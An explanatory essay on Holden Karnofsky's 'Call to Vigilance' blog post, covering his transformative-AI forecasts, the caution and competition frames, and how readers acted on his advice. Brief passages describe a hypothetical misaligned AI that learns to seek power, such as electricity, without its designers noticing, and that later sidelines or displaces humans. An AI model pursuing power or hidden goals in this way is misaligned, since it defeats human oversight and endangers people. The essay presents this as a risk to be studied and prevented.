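# Holden Karnofsky's "Call to Vigilance": why it asked readers to prepare for advanced AI without giving them a plan

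## The post and the series it closes

*Call to Vigilance* is a short blog post by Holden Karnofsky about how to respond to the possibility that advanced AI could remake the world within the lifetimes of people alive today. Karnofsky published it on 15 September 2021 on his blog, Cold Takes, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. It is the last piece in his "most important century" series.

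Writers who want attention for a neglected problem usually end with a "call to action", something concrete the reader can do. Karnofsky says this is hard in his case because so many questions remain open about which actions would help and which would do harm, so he offers a "call to vigilance" instead. He asks readers who find the series convincing to take whatever steps look clearly good today and otherwise put themselves in a better position to act when the time comes, rather than rush to do something and then move on.

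A call to prepare without a plan was odd coming from Karnofsky, whose job in 2021 was largely to find useful things to fund. He was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker he had co-founded after co-founding GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, mostly in global health. Open Philanthropy was more willing to take risks. He had come to the view in the series through years of conversation with other effective altruists and through research by Open Philanthropy's staff, and he claims little or no originality on his Cold Takes summary page, *The "most important century" blog post series*. He also thanks his wife there, Daniela Amodei, who is president of the AI company Anthropic, which Karnofsky joined in 2025.

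### The argument, one step at a time

The series is about *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out that the term refers to AI's effects, unlike "artificial general intelligence", which refers to what a system can do. The definition is loose because people can disagree about whether a given change is big enough. But it lets people ask whether a machine would upend the economy without first settling whether it is conscious or good at everything.

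In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky makes the idea less vague by describing one kind of AI that would qualify. He calls it PASTA, for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", and it could do essentially all the human work of research and invention. PASTA could be one system or many. Karnofsky imagines companies training separate AIs to write papers, design manufacturing processes and judge whether a result is original or contains errors, with "manager" AIs assigning the work. No one would need to set out to build the whole thing, because different products, each earning its own money, might together come to cover every task that once required a human.

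PASTA comes first in the chain because research is limited by the number of minds available to do it. According to the Cold Takes summary, the economy ran for most of history on a loop in which more resources fed more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. One diagram starts with eight people and eight units of food. Each person has one idea, and each idea multiplies the food supply by 1.5. Together, the eight ideas multiply it by about 25.6, to 205 units, which can feed 205 people, who have 205 ideas. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when richer societies stopped turning extra resources into extra people. It would restart if resources could buy AIs that do research.

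The next step in the argument is therefore an explosion in productivity. Standard models of economic growth imply that a technology able to automate innovation completely would send productivity to infinity this century. No real economy does that, so Karnofsky takes this to mean that growth could speed up until it hit physical limits. He adds that even today's growth of a few percent a year cannot last another 10,000 years, because the galaxy does not contain enough atoms. The argument depends on the explosion to place civilization's spread through the galaxy in this century. Plenty of people will grant that the spread might happen some day but expect it in the year 3000 or 12000, and they may well be right if research continues at a human pace.

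This is probably the most contestable link. The world has far more researchers than it had fifty years ago, but technological progress has not sped up to match. Rob Wiblin raised that objection in a July 2025 interview with Karnofsky, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Karnofsky agreed that ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, but he expected AI to increase the number of researchers so much more than the last fifty years had that it would outweigh this effect. He was less sure about a related worry, that an AI company with a million extra researchers and no extra computer chips would soon run out of experiments it had the computing power to run. He gave 50/50 odds that, if AI could match human researchers one for one at AI research, the next six to twelve months would bring as much progress in AI as the previous several years.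 That is a much weaker claim than the models' projection of infinity, but the odds are still alarming.

Karnofsky's main example of what this technology could produce is *digital people*, hypothetical computer simulations of minds that could be copied and run at different speeds. He supposes that they would be fully conscious and live in virtual environments. Such a world could be free of disease and poverty, or a few people could hold absolute power over everyone else permanently. Either way, it might be extremely stable. The argument depends on stability as much as on speed, because this century would matter less if later generations could undo what it settles. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky explained the worry in terms of dictators. Heads of state die and their regimes tend to drift or decay, but a dictator who could make digital versions of himself to supervise everyone might avoid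 both problems.

The other candidate to run the future is *misaligned AI*, AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. Karnofsky traces the danger to the way developers train modern systems. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, became very strong without anyone telling it how to think, and an engineer who looks inside it to see why it made a move finds mostly a vast set of numbers. This kind of training selects for results, and a system can get good results while acquiring some other aim. Suppose a PASTA system gets a positive signal whenever it ends up controlling more electric power, because new technology and new money usually bring more electricity. It might come to seek the electricity itself, and its designers might not notice until the system was strong enough for this to matter. Evolution is a loose precedent,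 since it selected humans for passing on their genes, yet many humans care more about status or enjoyment.

The *alignment problem* is how to build powerful AI that does not end up this way. The series originally had no post about it. Six days after *Call to Vigilance*, Cold Takes published a guest post on why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning, and Karnofsky then added it to the middle of the series.

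People alive now have something to influence because the future could lead to digital people or to misaligned AI. If the galaxy ended up the same either way, it would hardly matter how carefully people built the first systems. In his introduction to the series, *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky writes that it is very unclear whether the outcome would be good or bad, and that the important point is that it could go many different ways.

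A follow-up note on Cold Takes, *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, distinguishes a modest sense of the phrase from a grand one. In the modest sense, this century is the best chance that humans as we know them will ever have to shape what comes after them. Karnofsky gives that at least even odds if something like PASTA arrives before 2100. In the grand sense, this century fixes the values of civilizations that then fill the galaxy for billions of years, which would make it the most important century for all intelligent life there. He gives that at least 25%, on the same condition. Multiplying both by his two-in-three chance of transformative AI this century gives roughly one in three and one in six. He did not mean the figures to be precise.

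Any given century is very unlikely to be the most important one, which is an obvious reason for suspicion. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its guide to the series, *This could be the most important century*, refers readers to a paper by the philosopher Will MacAskill for reasons to be sceptical. Karnofsky replies that our century looks strange even without considering AI. The world economy is growing faster than it did for nearly all of history, at a rate that cannot continue for long. Even if humanity waits 100,000 years to leave for the stars, everyone alive today still lives in the tiny fraction of time in which the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated. These points lower the burden of proof, but Karnofsky still needed a forecast to argue for *this* century in particular.

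### The forecast and how it has aged

In a footnote to *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky puts the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, and about two-thirds by 2100. He set out the estimates behind this forecast in *AI Timelines* (2021).

| Estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's overall view | more than 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |
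| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| "Biological anchors" | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| "Semi-informative priors" | 8% | 13% | 20% |

The survey asked researchers about human-level machine intelligence, and the minority who got a slightly different wording gave much later dates. The biological anchors report estimates when someone could afford to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do. The semi-informative priors report ignores nearly all technical detail and relies on how long people have tried to build such AI, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. Other reports concluded that economic history does not rule out growth above 30% a year by 2100.

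Karnofsky's own numbers are close to those from the survey and the biological anchors and far above those from the priors, so anyone who distrusted brain comparisons and researchers' guesses had good reason to arrive at lower numbers. He disclosed that many of the reports came from Open Philanthropy, although outside experts reviewed most of them. He also conceded that no field of experts on the question existed, but answered that there might be no time to wait for one. He compared the situation to a slow-motion COVID-19, in which anyone who looks can find the case for expecting something big, but it fits no pattern that institutions are used to handling.

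Five years on, the forecast looks too slow, if anything. Karnofsky's own view moved first. In October 2023, in *We’re Not Ready*, he wrote of a more than 10% chance of transformative AI "within a few years", where in 2021 he had attached the same figure to a span of fifteen. He added that if such AI came soon, on something like the current trajectory, the risk of a world run by misaligned AI was somewhere between 10% and 90%. (That range is so wide that it mostly tells readers he considered the risk serious and could not pin it down.)

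By late 2026 AI was doing a fair amount of what the series had described as hypothetical. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave examples that October in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, which he published as *Import AI 477* (2026). He said people had used AI systems to propose solutions to two longstanding mathematical problems, the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and the Jacobian conjecture, and that in many such cases the core insights came from the AI. He also said that AI was contributing to its own development, and that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He told the economists there that the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence makes progress too fast for people to follow, had begun.

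Clark's company sells the technology, and writing ten times as much code doesn't mean making ten times as much progress. Current systems also fall short of PASTA, which would have to do essentially all the work of research, including choosing the questions and running the laboratories, which humans still do. But AI has moved closer to it. In 2026 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15% in its author's earlier estimate. That milestone is narrower than transformative AI, but by the series' own reasoning it is the one most likely to lead to the rest. The new estimate is nearly three times the minimum probability that Karnofsky gave transformative AI in 2021, with a deadline eight years earlier.

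### The mood of the post

Much of *Call to Vigilance* is about how it feels to believe this argument, and very little of it repeats the argument itself. Karnofsky admits that the feeling is hard to convey. He describes his attitude as a mix of "intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance", rather than "excitement and motion" or "fear and avoidance".

Karnofsky compares two announcements in a small, joking table. If someone says that this could be a billion-dollar company, he thinks the appropriate reaction is "Woohoo, let's GO for it!" If someone says that this could be the most important century, he thinks the appropriate reaction is to trail off, not know what to say, "somewhat want to vomit", and sit down to think. In his view, someone who hears that AI will change everything and feels mainly the thrill of a big opportunity has not taken in what the claim means.

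The post also includes an animated view from the window of an aeroplane speeding down a runway. The passengers don't know why they are moving so fast or what comes next. In the Cold Takes summary, Karnofsky extends the comparison. He writes that reading commentary on world events is like hearing the passengers discuss how to wear a seatbelt most comfortably, say that life's best moments are spent with family watching the white lines whoosh by, or argue over whose fault the background roar is.

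The picture conveys the mood better than the argument. Passengers can't steer, while Karnofsky insists throughout the series that people alive today have some chance to affect the outcome. But he pictures himself as a passenger too. He writes that he would love to tell the others what is going on and which future they should plan for, but he hasn't figured it out.

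## Why the post offers no plan of action

Karnofsky spends only a couple of sentences of *Call to Vigilance* on why he has no plan to offer, because he had made the argument the day before. It is in Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?*, which Karnofsky published on 14 September 2021. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Which actions will make this century go better depends on which dangers of transformative AI are the biggest.
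2. There are two main views about that, and people who hold them often favour opposite actions.
3. Nobody knows how much weight each view deserves, largely because nobody knows how hard it will be to build powerful AI that does what its makers want.
4. So for many important actions, such as starting an AI lab or campaigning for more safeguards, it is very hard to say whether they would help or do harm.
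5. People will understand the situation better later on, and will still have chances to act.

Conclusion: readers should take the few actions that look good on either view, and otherwise get ready.

Karnofsky argues for most of this at some length, but he mostly hopes that time will bring both understanding and further chances to act. The case for vigilance depends on how well founded that hope is.

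### Two views of the danger

In the *caution frame*, the main danger is that people develop powerful AI too fast or too carelessly, and everyone loses. Karnofsky explains this frame by ranking four ways the world might move from today's humans to digital people, AI or something equally strange.

The worst outcome is misaligned AI, which fills space in pursuit of its own goals and sidelines humans or drives them extinct. The next worst is what he calls *adversarial technological maturity*, in which developers avoid misalignment but digital people or obedient AIs can copy themselves without limit and spread through space. Whoever copies and spreads fastest gains the most influence, so countries may race each other or go to war, and the least careful may end up outnumbering everyone else. One digital person and their copies could permanently rule much of the galaxy. Even suspecting that a rival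 is planning this would be a reason to attack first.

The second-best transition is negotiation and governance, in which countries see the free-for-all coming and agree on limits. For example, they might allow each country or person to create a certain number of digital people, with human rights protections, in a certain region of space. The best transition is reflection, in which the world coordinates well enough to delay every irreversible step while people work out together what they want from the future. Karnofsky takes this idea from the philosopher Toby Ord's "Long Reflection". He admits that nobody knows whether it would reach a fair result, and that hardly anyone was discussing it.

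Karnofsky doesn't treat this ranking as absolute. If a free-for-all gave power to people who deliberately inflict suffering, it could be worse than misaligned AI. But if the ranking is about right, there is a strong case for going slowly. He suggests building trust between the major powers, perhaps with an AI version of the Pugwash conferences on reducing the risk of war, and discouraging governments and investors from "shoveling money into AI research".

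The *competition frame* is the view that what matters most is which country, company or people get powerful AI first. If one country develops PASTA before the others, its government could decide whether and how to regulate an explosion of new technologies. A lot would depend on whether that government was authoritarian, whether it understood the risks, and whether it would use its lead to entrench one group's power. Karnofsky doesn't feel great about any government on this last point. People who think they know how different governments would do on these points might push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries.

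The competition frame and adversarial technological maturity both involve rivals trying to get ahead, but the frame is a view about what to do before advanced AI exists, while adversarial technological maturity is a condition the world might fall into afterwards. A coalition could race, win by a wide margin, and use its lead to prevent that condition. It could also win and be no better off. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for someone who is selfish. If that is right, a country that cares only about itself might still do better to slow down, which is a problem for the competition frame on its own terms.

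### Speeding up a favoured lab

A donation that speeds up an AI lab whose leaders seem wise makes the future better in the competition frame but worse in the caution frame. A donor using the competition frame would reason that some lab is going to build PASTA first, that its leaders will have a lot of say over which systems to release and how to deal with governments, and that it had better be these people. In the caution frame, the donation brings PASTA closer for everyone, leaves less time for alignment research and gives rival labs a reason to hurry. The owners' wisdom hardly matters if the resulting system has goals of its own.

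The frames don't always correspond to going fast or slow. Someone who cares mostly about caution could still want one country to move fast now, so that it gets far enough ahead to slow down later. Karnofsky mentioned this possibility in 2021, and in the July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours he endorsed something close to it. He thought the United States might find it easier to make a deal against racing if it had a big lead, because when two countries are close, either could win by breaking the deal. Whether the donation helps therefore depends on how hard alignment is, how rivals respond, and whether the lab would use its lead for safety, none of which a donor is likely to know.

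People close to Karnofsky have faced this choice in practice. Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about AI for decades. He wrote in 2026 that when MIRI privately raised early doubts about OpenAI, it was told that supporting Sam Altman and Elon Musk's effort was crucial because Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was untrustworthy. This argument rests entirely on the competition frame. Bensinger considers Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI a disaster, and doubts that people in its circle can tell a lab slightly better than its rivals from one good enough to succeed.

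The same dispute now surrounds Anthropic. Critics say that by staying at the frontier it encourages the race and may cancel out its own safety research. In the interview, Karnofsky replied that too many other players don't want to slow down. He expected that if everyone who shared his worries left the AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the result would be bad on net. He has a large financial stake in that answer through his wife, though it could still be correct. It is at least a claim about how rivals behave, which is easier to check than who the good guys are.

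### Why he feared that competition would win out

Karnofsky expected most people to favour the competition frame for bad reasons. "Helping the good guys beat the bad guys" is more stirring than helping everyone avoid a disaster caused by sloppy design, and people are too sure which countries and companies are the good ones. Speeding up a favoured lab is also more exciting than urging restraint, and more likely to make you rich. And people more easily fear falling behind a frightening rival than a bad long-run outcome for the galaxy, especially when misaligned AI makes them think of *The Terminator*.

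These are reasons to distrust the popularity of the competition frame, but they don't show that the frame is wrong. A critic could list similar reasons to distrust the appeal of caution, such as that it flatters people who already work on AI safety. Karnofsky's direct argument for caution is his judgment that misaligned AI and adversarial technological maturity are much worse than the other transitions and have a real chance of happening. Even so, he put "serious weight on both frames" and was quite uncertain which was more important, "if either is".

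### The survey

Karnofsky thought it would help most to know how hard the alignment problem is. If it is very hard, rushing to build advanced AI is close to suicidal and caution should take priority. But if it is easy, whoever builds advanced AI first will probably be able to use it as they like, so it matters a great deal who that is.

To show how far apart the experts were, Karnofsky cited Bensinger's informal survey from May 2021, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two academic centres. Only 44 replied. They estimated the probability that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%. One respondent put both at about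 2%, while another gave 98% and 96%. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at the main organisations would give the first outcome more than a 10% chance. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 (58%) did.

Part of the spread is probably due to respondents reading the question differently. A future can be "drastically less" valuable than it might have been and still be wonderful, and one respondent said they had split the difference between that reading and outright ruin. Another gave 50% for the second question but thought a narrower reading would lower it to about 15%. Still, different readings are unlikely to explain the gap between 2% and 98%. A more detailed private survey about "doom" before 2070 got answers from under 1% to over 50%, and Karnofsky knew very thoughtful people at both ends.

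Disagreement doesn't obviously rule out action. I think it is nearly right, as a reason for concern, to take the median estimate and conclude that a 30% chance of losing most of the value of the future is enough to justify caution. But this doesn't supply a plan, because a reader could accept that estimate and still not know whether slowing a particular lab would lower the risk of misalignment, or raise it by handing the lead to someone more reckless.

 

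Alignment was one of several open questions. Karnofsky was also unsure whether transformative AI would arrive within 10 to 20 years or much later, whether AI systems would go from limited to very capable quickly or gradually, and whether governments or private companies should lead. Nor did he know what a government should do if it gained the power to speed up science dramatically.

### The actions he called robustly helpful

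A *robustly helpful action* is one that looks good whichever frame turns out to be right. Karnofsky listed four kinds:

- technical research on alignment, such as training AI on human feedback or working out how a system reasons
- the pursuit of *strategic clarity*, which means knowing enough about the risks to tell which actions help and which harm
- helping governments and societies become "nicer", with more inclusive values and more thoughtful leaders
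- spreading these ideas and building communities of people who take them seriously, especially in AI labs and governments

Karnofsky was lukewarm about donations. He wrote that sending $1 trillion to the right place would not let everyone stop worrying, because too few people understood the problem well enough to spend it.

Making governments nicer is a safe recommendation mainly because it is so vague. Alignment research is much more specific, and it can backfire. OpenAI used one alignment technique, training on human feedback, to build ChatGPT, which did much to set off the commercial AI race. In 2025 Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a promising alignment technique might draw people away from a better one, or make them think they had solved the problem when they hadn't.

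Spreading the ideas is the most doubtful item. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2023) described how it goes wrong. Suppose you want to persuade a friend that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it carelessly is dangerous. You start with the power, because the friend won't care about the danger without believing in that first. But the power is also easier to understand, so the friend takes in only that and tries to help the right country build AI as fast as possible. Karnofsky had seen something like this in "multiple significant instances", though he gave no examples. He worried most about national security officials, whose instinct is to stay ahead of other countries.

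A few months later, Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) made a similar point from outside the movement. It argued that voters trust the national security establishment with threats to survival, so more talk of doom gives that establishment more influence over AI. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, reports that in the industry's early days Yudkowsky, who became the best-known prophet of AI doom, inspired a co-founder of DeepMind and helped connect the company with Thiel, an early investor in AI. This well-known case is only partly one of warnings backfiring, because Yudkowsky had started out wanting to speed AI up.

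In a footnote to his 2023 post, Karnofsky lists the precautions he took against exciting the wrong people. One was to end the series, in *Call to Vigilance*, by arguing against being too "action-oriented", so he left out a plan partly to control what readers did with the message. Another, he says, was to raise misaligned AI in two pieces before discussing how soon transformative AI might come. The series now follows that order, but one of the two pieces was the guest post he added after the series had ended, so people who read along in 2021 got less warning than the footnote suggests. He still thought raising awareness was better than the alternative, a world with perhaps more time but almost nobody paying attention.

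Building communities raises the same worry on a larger scale. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Sixty percent listed a programme or organisation funded by the grantmaker's team among the four biggest influences on their careers. The funder ran the survey and found some respondents through those same organisations, so the figure is probably too high, but the funded work probably had some effect. It is harder to say where those careers lead. One commenter on the piece argues that if you count DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as products of such work, it has probably done more harm than good. The grantmaker replies that you must then also count the whole movement concerned with AI risk, and that a world with slower AI progress would have been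 less aware of the danger when it came.

A commenter from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, says that its alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in jobs advancing AI's capabilities by eight to one. The commenter also guesses that one new safety researcher offsets about a hundred new capabilities researchers, because safety is so neglected. If so, the good MATS does far outweighs the harm. But that conclusion depends almost entirely on the guess, which seems hard to test. Bensinger put the chance that effective altruism's overall effect on AI risk has been positive at only about 55%.

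### When waiting beats acting

The following calculation, which is not Karnofsky's, illustrates when this kind of uncertainty justifies waiting. Suppose an action does one unit of good with probability *p* and one unit of harm otherwise. Acting now has an expected value of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. If you wait until you know whether the action helps, there is a probability *q* that you can still take it. You will act only if it helps, so waiting has an expected value of *qp*. Waiting is better whenever *q* is greater than (2*p* − 1)/*p*.

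The last column shows the case where waiting has only a 10% chance of revealing the answer. If it reveals nothing, you take the same gamble later, provided you still can.

| Chance the action helps (*p*) | Value of acting now | Waiting wins if *q* exceeds | The same, if waiting probably teaches nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

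If an action is barely more than 50% likely to help, it is better to wait, even if the opportunity will almost certainly disappear. An action that is 90% likely to help is nearly always worth taking right away. Karnofsky gave roughly this advice in 2021, when he told readers to do the robustly good things now and hold off on the rest.

The advice gets weaker if waiting teaches little. If it teaches nothing, acting now is always better, since delay can only lose you the opportunity. The advice also gets weaker when deadlines are short. At *p* = 0.6, waiting is better than acting if the opportunity has a 50% chance of surviving, but worse if the chance falls to 25%, and the date Karnofsky forecasts has moved much closer since 2021. Nor have experts converged much. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave their odds of human extinction or permanent disempowerment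 before 2100, and the answers ran from 5% to 95%. The question was broader than those of 2021, but answers this far apart fall well short of the clarity Karnofsky was hoping for.

The calculation also assumes that whoever learns the answer gets to make the choice. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that "option value" is a bad concept in policy because, if you give a government the power to choose either option, you don't know who will be in office when it decides.

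### How often work on AI backfires

In the same interview, Rob Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether people could now find AI projects that were at least 60% likely to do good, or whether the odds were still more like 51/49. Karnofsky thought there was somewhat more clarity than ten years earlier, "but not a tonne". He said that anyone who is confident of improving the next several billion years is wrong.

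One of his larger concerns was that techniques for controlling AI might help a group of humans seize power, or keep unsophisticated humans in charge forever when the AIs would have done better. On a smaller scale, a safety researcher might do excellent work but annoy the wrong person. He put the odds at "worse than 51/49", and expected them to get closer to "50+ε%", just above even, as people learned more about all the considerations.

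Wiblin suggested a shorter horizon. He thought that if today's work on alignment, security or understanding AI's internal reasoning mattered at all, the odds were about 60/40 that people asked in 20, 30 or 50 years would say it had been for the best. He also thought any given piece of work most likely wouldn't matter. Karnofsky broadly accepted that 60/40 is more reasonable for smaller ambitions, but said that most people go into AI because the stakes are enormous. He said that people who want a smaller and more reliable benefit should consider global poverty or farm animal welfare.

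Wiblin also pointed to a case where caution and competition can't both be satisfied. You would probably want few AI projects under tight control to prevent misaligned AI, but you would want to spread AI as widely as possible to prevent a human power grab. Karnofsky added that nearly any policy pushes the world one way or the other, and that even alignment research shapes policy, so most work on AI has close to a 50% chance of doing harm.

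Wiblin thought it harsh to say that doubling *all* the effort on AI safety would be only 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better than that, because the noise shrinks as the number of people grows. If ten thousand independent projects each had a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm, together they would do more good than harm about 98% of the time. But real projects aren't independent, and many will go wrong together if the whole field is wrong about how hard alignment is.

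Karnofsky still did not recommend waiting. He told listeners who were worried about AI but had never looked for a job in the field that not looking was "insane", and that 51/49 odds on perhaps the most important event in human history were worth taking. In 2021 he had treated uncertainty about which actions would help as a reason to hold back until things became clearer. By 2025 he expected further thought to bring the odds closer to even, and if he was right, waiting for it would achieve little.

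## What readers were asked to do, and how they responded

In *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky suggested several things readers could do while they waited to see what action to take, and gave them a form to fill in so that people like him could find them later.

### The suggestions

Karnofsky told readers to learn about the fields that matter and to have more to do with them. He named AI, science and technology in general, and the relevant parts of policy and national security. He included science and technology because so much of his argument depends on an explosion in research. The suggestion about policy and national security fits awkwardly with his later worries, because by 2023 national security officials were the people he was most afraid of making excited about powerful AI. In 2021 he gave readers no advice about what to tell those officials.

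He also suggested that readers take opportunities to move their careers towards relevant work. That June, in *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists*, he had advised people to build an "aptitude", a skill they could practise in many kinds of job, including jobs with no link to effective altruism, and later apply to whatever work turned out to matter. (Longtermists are people who give great weight to how the far future goes.) Examples include software engineering and explaining ideas to new audiences. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, tended to recommend paths to particular roles on particular problems. Karnofsky's approach suits people who don't know what the world will need. For example, a good engineer who comes to think that a lab is doing harm can use the same skill somewhere else.

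*Reflect on Your Career Aptitudes (Exercise)* turns Karnofsky's idea into a worksheet that takes about an hour. It is meant for students and people early in their careers, and it calls his post one of the most important things for them to read.

The sharpest complaint about the advice came from a reader who had tried to follow it. About six months after reading the careers post, this reader wrote that it had probably made their plans worse by giving them the idea that they could carry on with life as normal while paying slightly more attention to building skills. They thought the alignment problem would probably stay unsolved if many people did the same. They preferred to work out what has to happen for the future to go well, and then learn whatever that requires. But they granted that the safer approach is right for many people, and suspected they were now investing too little in their own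 skills.

This applies at least as well to *Call to Vigilance*. Almost anyone can "put themselves in a better position". A programmer who reads about AI at weekends has done so, as has one who quits to retrain as a safety researcher, and Karnofsky gives no way to tell whether either has done enough. The same reader offered a decent test, which is that people who take career advice seriously should be suspicious if they end up doing roughly what they had already planned.

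Karnofsky thought it was very important to meet other people who share the concern, and believed this had been one of the biggest reasons people came to do high-impact work. The best survey evidence mostly supports this. 80,000 Hours (2025) reports that in the 2024 survey of effective altruists, personal connections ranked first when respondents named the largest influences on their ability to do good. But the survey reached people who had joined a community and stayed, and you would expect them to credit the people they met there.

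He named effective altruism as the best place to find such people. When a commenter asked which community was second best, Karnofsky answered "Not particularly, sorry!" and mentioned only that some groups worry about AI without calling themselves effective altruists, such as people connected to or inspired by MIRI. So he gave readers who were put off by effective altruism almost no alternative. That had changed by May 2024, when Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* that talking directly about AI safety seemed to bring in more people than talking about effective altruism, and that some organisers had switched.

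Finally, Karnofsky told readers to take any robustly helpful opportunity they came across, such as the alignment research he had recommended the day before.

### The sign-up form

The post's most concrete request was for readers to fill in a form. Karnofsky admitted that this might feel less satisfying than signing a petition or making a donation, but said it would be helpful. In his day job, he or a colleague was often looking for a particular kind of person, perhaps to fill a job at an organisation they funded or to give expert advice. He expected more such openings, and thought a major challenge would be "knowing who's out there", what they could do and whether they wanted to help.

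Others had noticed the same shortage. When 80,000 Hours launched a census of people open to longtermist work in 2022, it said organisations had been asking for a shareable list of potential hires "for years". Over the next two years it shared the answers with more than 150 organisations and individuals hiring or looking for co-founders. In 2024 it ran a new census for people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Anyone with an up-to-date CV could finish it in two minutes. 80,000 Hours promised to share the answers only with people whose work it thought was positive, and not for jobs advancing AI's capabilities. This partly addressed the worry that recruiting for AI safety ends up supplying staff for the race to build advanced AI.

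On 25 June 2024 Karnofsky added a note to *Call to Vigilance* sending readers to the new census, which he called more up to date than his own form and "more likely to be actively used". The note suggests that his form was little used by then, though there seem to be no public figures on how many people filled it in or whether anyone found work through it. 80,000 Hours has since replaced the census with a user portal, which it launched in a test version in late 2025, according to its *Half-year update*.

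80,000 Hours also runs a headhunting service that searches a list of this kind, and its records give much better figures on whether such lists work. It paused the service in January 2021, eight months before Karnofsky posted his form, partly because early data suggested that advising people on their careers did more good for the money. It restarted the service in 2023, when it knew more candidates, saw more jobs worth filling, and thought transformative AI was more likely to come soon. By mid-2025 it had run 491 searches and knew of 24 placements in which its search had made some difference, or about one for every twenty searches, though there may have been others it hadn't heard about.

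The service has grown a lot since. When advertising jobs at 80,000 Hours in the summer of 2026, De Santis wrote that the database held more than 16,000 candidates, that the team had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter, and that it had helped place more than 40 people since 2025.

Even so, the list misses most of the people who get the jobs. In *Talent Database Lead*, an advert from the same summer, 80,000 Hours estimates that the candidates it sends an employer have a one-in-six chance of including the person eventually hired. About half of the people hired were never in the database, and for the most important searches the figure is closer to two-thirds. If half were in the database and only a sixth made it onto the list, the headhunters overlooked about two in three of the eventual hires in the database. 80,000 Hours says that this can happen because it doesn't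 know enough about a person's experience, strengths or interests, and that much of what makes someone right for a job is hard to see in a CV.

Karnofsky was right that finding people would be hard, but a short form could solve only part of that problem, and finding people was not always the main problem. In 2024 Todd thought so many junior people had become interested in AI safety that the biggest shortage might be of people to mentor and manage them. A year later the headhunters said their main constraint was the number of good jobs.

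Some readers who wanted to help had presumably been waiting. In January 2024, Karnofsky's *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* told anyone "waiting for the right moment" that this might be it. The post was his first in almost a year, although *Call to Vigilance* had told readers to expect news on his blog of other ways to connect with people. He asked readers who didn't suit the jobs to spend ten minutes thinking of people who might, and to send them a note.

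### What readers said about the post

*Call to Vigilance* drew little direct response. Apart from the question about other communities, one early commenter asked why Karnofsky kept writing about a "galaxy-wide" civilization rather than a bigger one. He replied that the galaxy was convenient because he could easily estimate things like how long it would take to reach the edge. He thought a civilization could expand further, but expected it to meet another one with a different origin somewhere beyond the galaxy, which would complicate his estimates. Neither exchange was about whether readers should wait.

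Later comments were more about how the post had aged. About three and a half years after it was published, one reader wrote that a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 now seemed incredibly low, and asked how Karnofsky's forecasts had changed. Another pointed to a 2025 interview in which Karnofsky described much more straightforward ways to help. Someone also translated the post into Italian.

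The reading list for a discussion group that met in October 2021 suggests that even people who took the series seriously gave the post little attention. Interintellect's *High Stakes, Fragile Porcelain* (2021) advertised a two-hour conversation about the series, and one of its two main questions was what an appropriate response might look like. The required reading included three of Karnofsky's pieces and an interview with him, but not *Call to Vigilance*, where he answers that question.

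### What readers said about the series

The interview was with Ezra Klein, whose podcast brought the series a far larger audience than a blog could. The New York Times' *Transcript* (2021) dates it to 5 October, less than three weeks after *Call to Vigilance*. Klein warned listeners that the conversation would go to "some very strange places" and said he had "a lot of trouble believing" the wilder predictions. He also asked whether people should perhaps just not build this kind of AI. Karnofsky said that if it were up to him, the world would go slowly and involve many people in the decisions, but that the economic incentives were too strong for everyone to stop.

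At least one listener changed careers after hearing about the posts on Klein's podcast. In a review of the series, this person wrote that they had previously thought AI was a long way off and would matter about as much as other technologies. They came to expect transformative AI within a few decades and decided to become an alignment researcher "in part because of these posts". They guessed that, with an audience as big as Klein's, they were not the only one. That seems likely, but this is one person's account, and people unmoved by the series had little reason to review it.

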